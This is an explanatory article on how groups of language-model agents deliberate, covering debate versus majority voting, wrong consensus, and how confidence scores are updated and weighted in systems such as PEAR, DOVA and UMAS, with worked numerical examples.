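# Critique and confidence in groups of language-model agents: when deliberation converges on right answers and when on shared errors

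## How a group of language-model agents deliberates

In multi-agent deliberation, several language-model *agents* answer the same question. An agent is one language model with its own prompt and message history. Each agent first answers alone, then reads some of the others' answers, or their criticisms of its own, and may revise. After one or more rounds of reading and revising, a rule turns the group's answers into a single output. The agents can be different models, but more often they are copies of the same model, which give different answers because a language model picks its words partly at random.

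Most papers call the exchange *multi-agent debate*, though in many designs no agent has a side to defend. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of it: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024, and 70 from 2025 (the search ended that July). Some studies tried several designs, so the review covered 151 designs, 81.5% of which used copies of a single model within a debate.

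The name "multiagent debate" and the basic method date from May 2023, when Du, Li and colleagues published *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds. Each copy solved the problem, received the other two solutions, and then gave an updated answer. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a vote among three got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The paper also reports that debates usually settled on one answer, which the agents would confidently affirm even when it was wrong.

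### Voting without talking

A *majority vote* combines several answers with the least computation, because the agents don't converse. It takes the most frequent answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes. When all the answers are samples from one model, the method is called *self-consistency*. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it a year before debate was introduced. The method samples $m$ worked solutions, ignores the working, and outputs the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, the number of samples ending in $a$. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems.

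The method relies on wrong reasoning producing scattered answers while right reasoning keeps producing the same one. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happens to small models on most of the hard science problems it covers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. Agreement between a reasoning model's samples is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than the 2022 results would suggest. Newer models may also have less to gain from extra samples, since *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the benefit levels off early for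 them.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats voting as deliberation with zero rounds. This is the right baseline, because a group may outscore a single agent solely by having more answers to count. Only a comparison with a vote on the same group's first answers isolates the effect of discussion.

### The procedure

Published systems differ in almost every detail, and few contain all the parts below. A fairly complete example is PEAR, a system that changes which agents communicate with each other each round. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it in full notation in *PEAR*. The agents are numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$ and the rounds $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. In round 0, the agents answer before any contact with each other.

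1. Every agent answers alone. Agent $i$ produces a *proposal*, meaning an answer $y_{i,0}$ with its reasoning, and a *stated confidence* $c_{i,0}$, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. PEAR's scale runs from 1 to 5, and its prompt reserves the bottom for guesses and the top for fully verified solutions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use 0 to 10.

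2. Evaluations go out. In PEAR an agent reads the answer, reasoning and confidence of each agent it must criticise, and writes back a verdict with a justification. Plainer designs skip the criticism and simply pass the answers round. Others add a *critic*, an agent or trained model that evaluates proposals instead of making one. *MARS* (2025) has several reviewers, each with a reliability score between 0 and 1, and a meta-reviewer that reads their comments and rules the answer right or wrong. (The meta-reviewer's prompt also asks for a recommended answer, so the line between critic and participant can be thin.)

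3. Each agent revises, or declines to. It sees the question, its own last proposal and whatever has arrived, and produces $y_{i,t}$. PEAR also makes it accept or reject each critique explicitly, and keeps a running tally of whose critiques win acceptance.

4. Confidence changes along with the answer. The agent may simply state a new number, as in PEAR, or a formula may compute one from the evaluations of peers and critics.

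5. A test decides whether to go on. Many systems run a fixed number of rounds. *CollabEval* (2026), in which three agents grade a piece of text, stops when the grades no longer move or the rounds run out.

6. Something turns the last answers into one. Among the 97 designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify a formal rule, 46.4% took a majority vote and 20.6% required unanimity. Most of the others let a judge evaluate the arguments, or used scores or weights. ReConcile, as Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, describes it, picks the answer with the highest combined confidence behind it.

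Steps 2 to 5 repeat. In 47.0% of the designs in the survey all agents revise at once, each working from the previous round's messages, and in 42.4% they take turns, so that a late speaker has read answers which an early one has not. In the simultaneous case a round has a compact form, due to Choi and colleagues:

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\left(x;\ \{\, y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i) \,\}\right)$$

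Here $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers agent $i$ reads (its own included), and $\mathcal{D}$ is one call to the language model with the question and those answers in the prompt. Nothing in $\mathcal{D}$ refers to the correct answer, so anything that moves the group towards that answer has to come from the question and the messages.

### Who reads whom

The sets $\mathcal{N}(i)$ make up the *collaboration graph*, with the agents as points and permissions to communicate as links. A directed link from $u$ to $v$ lets $u$ send messages to $v$, but $v$ needs a second link to send messages back. In PEAR, however, a link from $u$ to $v$ means that $u$ may influence $v$ by criticising its proposal. Because $u$ must read the proposal first, $v$'s raw answer goes to $u$, against the direction of the link.

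Four ways of connecting the agents recur. For a group of five, the table lists the number of links in each and the number of rounds needed before one agent's first answer can affect every other agent's answer, if all agents revise at once.

| Graph | Who sends to whom | Links | Rounds to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | every agent to every other | 20 | 1 |
| Ring | each agent to the next, the last to the first | 5 | 4 |
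| Star | a hub to and from each outer agent | 8 | at most 2 |
| Chain | each agent to the next, the last to nobody | 4 | 4 from the first agent; never from the others |

Papers don't always use these names for the same arrangement. In some stars, the links run only inward, so the hub receives every outer agent's messages but sends none back. The ring in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) joins six agents with two-way links, which doubles the number of links in a one-way ring and roughly halves the longest path between agents. The chain in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also runs both ways. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), the chain runs one way, but each agent sees the answers of all the agents before it, not just the last. Two results about "chains" may therefore concern quite different arrangements.

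In the survey, 72.2% of the designs use the complete graph, counting two-agent debates. Motger and colleagues attribute this to convention, since few studies had compared the alternatives.

### Stable, agreed, correct

Papers use "converge" to mean one of three things: the agents' answers stop changing from round to round (stability), the agents all give the same answer (agreement), or they all give the right answer. The third is the goal, but people who need the answer don't have an answer key, so they can observe only stability and agreement.

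Three agents can stay split two to one for any number of rounds, so a group's answers can be stable without the group ever agreeing. A majority can also dissolve. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, then change to 13, 17 and 13 after they exchange reasoning. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong number.

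The dangerous case is *wrong consensus*, in which every agent gives the same incorrect answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *From Debate to Decision*. They had three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer 4,158 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro over four rounds, including the first answers. The agents ended unanimous on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of those, about one in seven. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in wrong consensus. This rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

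In 117 of the 586 errors, the agents already agreed on the wrong answer before deliberating, so deliberation doesn't account for all the errors. For the other 469, the count doesn't show how often a vote on the first answers would have been right. But the figures do show that unanimity, even among three models from different developers, doesn't guarantee a right answer.

### Confidence and the two kinds of change

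Stated confidence is the other thing an observer can see, and its value depends on *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated agent gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. It is also not enough, because an agent that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but an observer can't use its confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

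Language models tend to overstate their confidence. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 agents directly how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in each of several conflicting answers. Zhu and colleagues consider overconfidence serious enough that they train their agents to report calibrated confidence scores before using those scores in a debate.

A researcher who has an answer key can also sort revisions by their effect on accuracy. A *wrong-to-right* change corrects an error, a *right-to-wrong* change abandons a correct answer, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. The number of correct agents at the end is the number at the start, plus the wrong-to-right changes, minus the right-to-wrong ones. A net gain of zero can mean that no agent changed its answer, or that fifty new errors offset fifty corrections. *When Does Overriding the Majority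 Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same distinction to the group's output, where a "rescue" replaces an incorrect majority answer with a correct one and a "regression" does the reverse.

### Two rounds on a ring

In a made-up example of a deliberation, the agents must find the probability that three tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads, given that at least one toss comes up heads. The options are (A) 1/4, (B) 3/7, (C) 3/8 and (D) 1/2. Seven of the eight possible sequences contain a head, and three of those seven contain exactly two, so B is right. An agent that forgets the condition and divides by eight would get C.

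Five agents form a one-way ring with no critic, and all revise their answers at the same time. Each reads the previous answer, reasoning and confidence of the agent before it in the ring.

| Agent | Reads | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | B, 60% | B, 70% | B, 75% |
| 2 | 1 | C, 80% | C, 75% | C, 70% |
| 3 | 2 | B, 55% | C, 65% | C, 75% |
| 4 | 3 | D, 40% | B, 55% | C, 60% |
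| 5 | 4 | B, 70% | B, 70% | B, 75% |
| Majority vote | | B, 3 of 5 | B, 3 of 5 | C, 3 of 5 |

In round 1, agent 3 reads a confident C and switches from B, the correct answer, to C. In the same round, agent 4 reads agent 3's *first* answer and switches from D to B. In round 2, agent 4 reads agent 3's new answer and switches to C. That makes one wrong-to-right change and two right-to-wrong changes, so the number of correct agents falls from three to two (3 + 1 − 2). Comparing only the first and last columns would show no corrections and one loss, because agent 4 starts and ends with a wrong answer. Both methods give the same net result, but the number of corrections and losses a paper reports depends on which one it uses.

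The group as a whole counts as one regression, because its vote was right without deliberation and wrong after two rounds. Weighting the final votes by confidence would not have helped, since C has 205 points and B has 150. Average confidence rose from 61% to 71% while the share of correct agents fell from 60% to 40%. One question is not enough to judge calibration, but the same pattern over several hundred questions would clearly be overconfidence. The run also depends on its graph, because on a complete graph agent 3 would have read two other B answers in round 1 alongside the confident C.

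### Four views

Researchers agree that some runs go badly, like this one, and others go well, but they disagree about which is typical and why. Feng and colleagues argue that critique between agents improves answers, especially when it conveys confident dissent to agents that are unsure. Choi and colleagues argue that voting accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and that debate alone doesn't change the expected chance of a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues agree with this about ordinary debate, but argue that calibrated confidence can steer debate toward correct answers if the agents learn to use one another's confidence scores. A fourth view is that discussion spreads errors, so a group can end up agreeing more but answering correctly less often.

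## How confidence scores are updated from peers' and critics' evaluations

Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question with a stated confidence of 0.7. Two peers give the same answer with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and a critic objects to it with a confidence of 0.9. Depending on the system, the agent's updated confidence could be 0.47 or 0.80, or the system may not produce a numerical score. Knowing what the score should be helps in judging these results.

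### The benchmark: multiplying odds

Bayes' rule gives the right answer when the reliability of each evaluator is known. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so that 0.7 becomes 7/3. Each evaluation $E$ multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often that evaluation occurs when the answer is right than when it is wrong:

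$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a peer endorses 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that an answer is right. Starting from odds of 7/3, a probability of 0.70, one endorsement raises the odds to 14/3, or 0.82. A second, independent endorsement raises them to 28/3, or 0.90. The two endorsements are independent if the first peer's verdict doesn't help predict the second's, both among right answers and among wrong ones.

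If the second peer only copied the first, it would have endorsed the answer whether it was right or wrong. Its endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent's confidence should stay at 0.82. A system that multiplies the odds by 2 for each endorsement and reports 0.90 has counted the same evidence twice. If the second peer copies half the time and judges for itself otherwise, its ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the agent's confidence should rise to 0.86.

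Deliberation makes double counting hard to avoid because agents read one another's responses. Copies of one model can share errors even before they communicate. Repetition over rounds is worse. If a system counted the same two endorsements in each of three rounds, it would raise the agent's confidence from 0.7 to 0.993, even though the second and third rounds added no new evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, a critic's verdict deserves more weight than a peer's only if it better separates right answers from wrong ones. The peer above objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its objection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/3. An objection from a critic that rejects 15% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 1/4. In the example, this critic's objection cancels two independent endorsements and returns the agent's confidence to 0.70. If the second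 peer copied the first, the same objection leaves the agent's confidence at 0.54.

None of the update rules below uses measured ratios of this kind.

### Restating the number

In the most common method, the agent reads the other answers and restates its confidence without using a formula. In *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (2025), GPT-4o, Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-R1 do this whenever their first answers disagree, and a confidence-weighted vote after the last round decides the result. Confidence scores can also measure something other than correctness. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), each debater privately bets 0 to 100 on winning. The three evaluators in *CollabEval* restate their grades and confidence in turn. The third reads the revised views of the first and second evaluators, and because the first may have influenced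 the second, the third could count the first's view twice.

No one sets the weights here, so how much a critic's objection counts depends on the model receiving it, and models seem to give objections too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed, though this other model was fictitious. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and compared each change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

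When Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Suppose an agent's confidence is 0.7 and its adviser is right 60% of the time. Disagreement should lower the agent's confidence to 0.61, but a drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 0.46 and flip its answer. Agreement should raise its confidence to 0.78, and would raise it to about 0.79.

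Agents in a deliberation can usually see their previous answer, which makes them less likely to change it. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The overreaction to disagreement was still twofold after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. They found overreaction in GPT-4o too. Each trial had only one adviser, so the experiment can't show whether models discount a second adviser who has copied the first.

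Some systems correct the restated number before using it. *ReConcile* (2023) converts each agent's confidence to one of five voting weights (1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1), because models state high confidence so consistently that the raw numbers barely differ. Its designers chose these weights after comparing several sets on two benchmarks. The conversion widens the differences between agents' votes, but it doesn't use information about who influenced whom.

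### Scaling by peer votes

Shen and Shen (2026), in *DOVA*, use an explicit formula. DOVA is a research assistant made of several agents, which post findings to a shared workspace and vote on one another's posts. A post's weight is

$$w = c \cdot \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

where $c$ is the confidence its author gave it and $a$ is the mean vote, from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement. The critic's vote counts the same as a peer's. In the example, two votes of 1 and one of −1 average 1/3, so 0.7 becomes 0.47. Evenly split votes give $a = 0$ and halve the score to 0.35.

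Votes can therefore lower a score but never raise it, since even unanimous support leaves a score of 0.7 unchanged. An even split also lowers the score far more than it should. With the ratios used above, one endorsement and one objection from equally reliable peers should take the agent from 0.7 to 0.61. A set of neutral votes halves the score, although it contains no evidence either way. This matters little if $w$ is only used to rank posts against each other, but $w$ can't serve as a probability of being right.

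DOVA treats dissent more harshly, posting dissenting views at a fixed confidence of 0.3 however sure the dissenting agent was. Because votes can't raise a score, the post stays at or below 0.3 even if other agents support it. The final confidence that DOVA reports doesn't include the votes. It is the plain average of the agents' mean confidence at the start and the confidence after a last round of refinement.

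DOVA also computes an "agreement score", equal to 1 minus the variance of the agents' confidences. This score measures how similar the agents' confidences are, even when their answers differ, so two agents that are each 0.9 sure of opposite answers score 1. Shen and Shen chose all these rules by hand. Their comparison of DOVA with and without its parts reports values expected from the design rather than measured ones, so it provides no evidence that scaling by votes helps.

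### Averaging with a weight on oneself

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether news claims were true (0) or false (1). Each round, agent $i$ has a judgment $y_i$ and a stated confidence $p_i$, and the system computes a score from these and from the reports of its neighbours $N_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j \in N_i} p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j \in N_i} p_j + \varepsilon}$$

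The small constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If $s_i$ is at least 0.5, the agent's next judgment is "false", and otherwise it is "true". The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the agent relies on itself. All agents share one value of $\alpha$, which the researchers set by hand, trying 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Suppose that in the example the agent and its two peers say "false" and the critic says "true". The design has no separate role for a critic, so the critic is treated as a third neighbour, distinguished only by its confidence. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the score for "false" is 1.05/1.5, or 0.70. It rises to 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.75$ and falls to 0.61 at $\alpha = 0$. Without the critic, the score would be 1 for any $\alpha$, even if the agent and its peers each had a confidence of only 0.1. So $s_i$ is the share of the total confidence behind an answer, not the probability that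 the answer is right.

The formula gives the same result whether a peer worked out its answer or copied another peer's. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the second peer raises the score from 0.63 to 0.70 in either case.

The self-weight is also smaller than $\alpha$ suggests, because the formula adds up the neighbours' contributions instead of averaging them. If all agents are equally confident and $\alpha = 0.75$, an agent's current judgment gets 60% of the weight in its next one when it has two neighbours, but only a third when it has six. Comparing sparse and dense graphs at the same $\alpha$ therefore varies how much agents rely on their own judgments as well as the graph.

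Neighbours can also influence an agent outside the formula, because each round the agent reads their reports in its prompt before stating a new judgment and confidence. At $\alpha = 1$ the neighbours have no weight in the formula, yet the groups still took about three to five rounds to reach consensus, so the agents must have been changing their judgments in response to what they read, or at random. An $\alpha$ of 0.75 most often gave the best accuracy, but Han and colleagues compared the five values on the same claims they report results for, rather than fitting the weight on one set of claims and testing it on another.

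### Relative confidence along a link

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, replace the fixed self-weight with one that depends on how confident the neighbours are. They don't ask agents for a number. An agent's confidence $c$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to its whole response. It is always negative, and closer to zero means more confident. For each link from agent $j$ to agent $i$, the method computes

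$$r_{j \to i} = \frac{c_j - c_i}{c_i}$$

which is negative when $j$ is the more confident of the two. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes this to between 0 and 1. The agent's trust in its update is $w_i = 1 - \text{mean}_j\, \sigma(r_{j \to i})$, so confident neighbours produce high trust. The new score is then a moving average:

$$c_i^{\text{new}} = (1 - w_i)\, c_i^{\text{old}} + w_i\, c_i^{\text{response}}$$

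Here $c_i^{\text{response}}$ is the confidence of the response the agent writes after reading its neighbours. Real responses are long and have probabilities much lower than 0.7, but the logarithms of the numbers in the example show how the update works. The two peers and the critic get link values of 0.41, 0.61 and 0.33, so trust is 0.55. If the agent's new response has a confidence of 0.8, its score rises from 0.7 to 0.75.

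That calculation leaves out whether the critic endorsed or rejected the answer. If the critic had endorsed it with a confidence of 0.9, the trust would still be 0.55. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes cooperative peers, and that nobody can interpret a critic's confidence without knowing what the critique says. They also note that the method can't detect an error that all the agents share and are confident about.

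They don't mention that trust can't exceed 0.73. Both confidences are negative, so $r_{j \to i}$ can't fall below −1, which caps trust at that value. The old score therefore keeps at least 27% of the weight, however credible the neighbours are.

UMAS has no fitted parameters, and its scores don't go back to the agents. It averages the scores across all agents and rounds of deliberation into one confidence figure for the run. Li and colleagues tested how well this figure separates right outcomes from wrong ones in two deliberation systems, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is guessing). With Llama 4 Scout, the best existing method averaged 63.0%. Averaging the raw confidences over the whole run gave 70.3%, and adding the link weights gave 74.9%. With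 GPT-4o mini, the three figures were 64.9%, 71.5% and 74.0%. The link weights help, but most of the gain comes from using the whole run instead of only the final answer.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) takes its link weights from the agents' own reports. After responding, each agent reports a number from 0 to 1 for every message it received, high if it largely accepted the message and low if it criticised or rejected it. Unlike the UMAS formula, this method records how far the agent accepted each message, but it relies on the agent to describe its own behaviour accurately.

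*GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about images and uses a separate group of critics to check facts, logic and completeness. The weights still depend only on uncertainty, not on an agent's role. Agent $i$ with uncertainty $U_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta U_i}$, which the system recomputes each round. The designers set the sensitivity $\beta$ by hand.

### Confidence in the review

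A confidence score of 0.9 could mean that a critic is 0.9 sure an answer is wrong or that a peer is 0.9 sure it is right. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this ambiguity by attaching confidence to the review instead of the answer. Three copies of GPT-3.5 each solved a problem, reviewed the other two solutions step by step, and rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 10. Each agent then read the reviews of its own solution and revised it once, and a majority vote chose the final answer.

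Every agent is both peer and critic. In the example, the agent would receive two favourable reviews, which the reviewers rated 8 and 6, and an unfavourable one rated 9. No formula combines these ratings, so the agent decides how to use them when revising.

Xu and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the ratings. On six sets of maths problems the ratings raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Each set had at most 500 problems, so chance could explain any one of these gains, but accuracy rose on all six. On two sets of commonsense questions and two of symbolic puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on one set, didn't change on another, and fell by 0.2 and 1.2 points on the other two.

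Overconfidence is a likely reason. The researchers checked 600 reviews by hand from each of two sets, one of maths problems and one of puzzles about a table of penguins. Most reviews had ratings equivalent to 80% or more, but far fewer than 80% of those were correct, and the penguin reviews were the more overconfident. In one example, an agent wrongly calculated that two baskets held 9 eggs, and both peers approved its reasoning, with ratings of 9 and 7 out of 10. The agent still switched to the right answer, 30. It had approved both peers' correct solutions at 10 out of 10, so the ratings may have influenced the switch, but these were only one point above the higher rating for its own wrong solution.

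### Unanimous acceptance

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses verdicts and lists of faults instead of a score. In its system for maths problems, every specialist reviews every other specialist's attempt. Each review gives a verdict (accept, revise or reject) and lists any faults, with a type, a severity (fatal, major or minor) and a minimal fix for each. The system accepts an attempt only if every verdict is "accept" and no faults are listed. The review form also has a field for confidence, but the acceptance rule doesn't use it.

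The agent in the example fails because the critic objects, and it would fail even if the critic's only objection were minor. The designers chose this rule by hand. It gives every reviewer a veto, so a critic has no more power than a peer.

Requiring unanimous acceptance filters out most wrong answers but also rejects many right ones. With the benchmark figures, if the two peers and the critic judge independently, a right answer passes all three 54% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85) and a wrong one only 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). For an agent that starts at 0.7, acceptance should raise confidence to 0.95. Rejection should lower it only to 0.53, since nearly half of all right answers fail too. If the second peer copies the first, acceptance should raise confidence only to 0.91. Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent double counting, because a copied "accept" still counts as a separate vote.

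The specialist revises a failed attempt using the list of faults, and when the rounds run out, a chair writes the final answer from whatever is available. With three GPT-5 specialists and at most three rounds, the procedure solved 33% of 856 maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 27% for a single agent. Hu and colleagues didn't test a looser acceptance rule, so how much the veto contributed is unknown.

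*Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives reviews a more limited role. A reviewer marks a response "keep" or "edit" and writes a complete response of its own. The reviews feed into the final vote but do not change the scores with which the agents start collaborating.

### Who sets the weights

| Rule | The agent at 0.7 becomes | How the critic counts | Source of the weights |
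|---|---|---|---|
| Restating, as in *CollabEval* | whatever it states | as the model sees fit | implicit in the language model |
| Shen and Shen | 0.47 | as one vote | formula chosen by hand |
| Han and colleagues | 0.61 to 0.80, for $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 | as one neighbour | $\alpha$ chosen by hand; confidence stated by agents |
| Li and colleagues | 0.75, if its new response is at 0.8 | as one neighbour, whatever its verdict | computed from response probabilities |
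| Xu and colleagues | no score | by the confidence of its review | stated by reviewers, interpreted by the reviser |
| Hu and colleagues | not accepted | as one veto | rule chosen by hand |

None of these rules gives an evaluation extra weight because it comes from a critic, and nobody fitted any of them to data on which evaluations turned out to be right. PEAR's tally of accepted critiques does adapt during a run, but an accepted critique can still be wrong.

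When the correct answers to a set of questions are known, the simplest way to use them is to fit a conversion from raw to calibrated confidence before agents exchange their scores, as in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025). This can reduce accuracy. When GPT-4o mini debated a Phi model on a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy was about 78% with most ways of handling confidence but 75.3% with one fitted conversion, which had given GPT-4o mini much lower confidence than Phi even on questions that GPT-4o mini had right.

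Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train one agent to report its confidence and another to use it. The first, a Qwen3-8B agent, gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives a reward of $1 - (Y - c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when the agent reports its true chance of being right. The second agent sees each answer with its confidence and learns to keep or revise the answer. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and training puts extra weight on words that the confidence score made more or less likely. The second agent therefore learns how much to rely on the score from the answer key rather than from a fixed formula.

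To test whether the trained reviewer used the confidence score, Fan and colleagues hid it or replaced it with a random one. On maths problems, accuracy was 78.7% with the real score, 77.4% with none and 73.1% with a random one. On logic problems, the figures were 76.6%, 76.3% and 73.9%. The reviewer clearly used the score, since random scores lowered accuracy, but it could judge most solutions nearly as well by reading them. The score mattered more when the second agent had to build on the first agent's search results to answer a larger question, where hiding it cut accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%.

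## The view that critique between agents improves answers

A majority vote uses only the agents' final answers, so it can't distinguish a sound solution from one with a mistake. For example, in a multiple-choice accounting question, a company begins the year with $30,000 of inventory, buys another $87,500 of goods, and makes $102,000 in sales, of which 40% is gross profit. The goods it sold therefore cost 60% of $102,000, or $61,200. That leaves $56,300 of inventory, which is option D.

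Feng and colleagues adapted this question from MMLU-Pro to illustrate PEAR. Three of their five agents choose C, one chooses E, and agent 3 chooses D, so a vote returns C. But two of the agents that choose C have correctly calculated $56,300 and picked the wrong letter. Agent 3 reads their working and points out the mismatch, and they switch to D. The other two misused the 40%, and they also switch after agent 3 shows them where. More votes from agents prone to the same mistakes would only have added support for C.

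Critique improves answers if agents can recognise a valid correction more reliably than they can avoid the original error. This is plausible in accounting or mathematics, where a reader can check each step. It is less plausible when the question tests recall, because a critic can offer little except its own memory.

The correction also has to reach the agents that need it. The last agent in a one-way chain can't correct anyone, and in a star, a mistaken hub influences every other agent. PEAR addresses this by choosing a new graph before each round.

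### How PEAR chooses critics

PEAR's agents rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and accept or reject every critique they receive. PEAR prompts each critic to find the first incorrect step in another agent's solution and correct only that step, without judging the solution by whether its answer matches the critic's own. It prompts the receiving agent to accept only logically sound corrections.

A short program, the router, decides who criticises whom. It starts from a fixed template in which every position has two critics, and varies which agent fills each position. With five agents there are ten links, and at most 120 ways to assign the agents. The router gives each candidate graph $E$ a score:

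$$S(E) = 0.4\,T(E) - 0.7\,I(E) - 0.7\,L(E)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1.

- $T$ rewards confident dissent. It is the share of links on which the critic has a confidence of at least 4, its target has a confidence of at most 3, and their answers differ.
- $I$ penalises agents that already have a lot of influence. If agent $s$ has influence $\rho_s$ and would criticise $d_s$ agents, then $I = \frac{1}{10}\sum_s \rho_s d_s$.
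- $L$ penalises unsure critics. A link from a critic with a confidence of 2 adds 1 to the penalty, a link from a critic with a confidence of 1 adds 2, and other links add nothing. Dividing the total by 20 gives $L$.

The router then picks a graph at random, with probability proportional to $e^{S/\tau}$. At a low temperature $\tau$ it nearly always picks the graph with the highest score, and at a higher temperature it picks others more often.

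After the agents revise, the router updates each critic's influence with a moving average:

$$\rho_s^{\text{new}} = 0.5\,\rho_s^{\text{old}} + 0.5\,a_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the share of the critic's targets that accepted its critique. Each agent's influence starts at 0, and a round's weight halves with each later round. After five rounds, a majority vote decides the answer.

The influence penalty applies whether an agent has been right or wrong. The penalty makes it harder for one persuasive agent to mislead the whole group, but it also lets a reliable critic correct fewer agents.

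### One round by hand

The table shows the agents in the accounting example before round 1 and two of the graphs the router could choose. Graph A is the one Feng and colleagues print for this round. Graph B swaps the positions of agents 3 and 5.

| Agent | Answer | Confidence | Criticises in graph A | Criticises in graph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | E | 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
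| 3 | D | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 4 | C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Only agent 3 is confident enough to earn points for dissent. In graph A it criticises all four other agents, so $T = 4/10$. Agent 5 is the only critic unsure enough to incur a penalty, and it has one link, so $L = 1/20$. No agent has any influence yet, so $I = 0$. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.125, the highest possible with this template.

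In graph B, agent 3 has one link and agent 5 has four, so $T = 1/10$, $L = 4/20$ and the score is −0.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the router would be about nine times as likely to choose graph A as graph B.

If all four agents accept agent 3's critiques, its influence rises from 0 to 0.5. In the example, they all now answer D with a confidence of 4, so $T$ and $L$ are zero for every graph and only influence affects the score. Agent 3's influence would lower the next score by 0.14 if the agent kept four targets, but by only 0.035 if it had one. The router therefore tends to move agent 3 to a less influential position.

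The figures Feng and colleagues print for this round don't follow from their formula. The paper gives graph A a score of 0.41 and an influence term of 0.20, although influence starts at zero. Its graph for the next round isn't a reassignment of graph A either, because every agent in it criticises exactly two others. When every position has the same number of outgoing links, $I$ and $L$ are the same for every assignment, so neither penalty can affect the choice.

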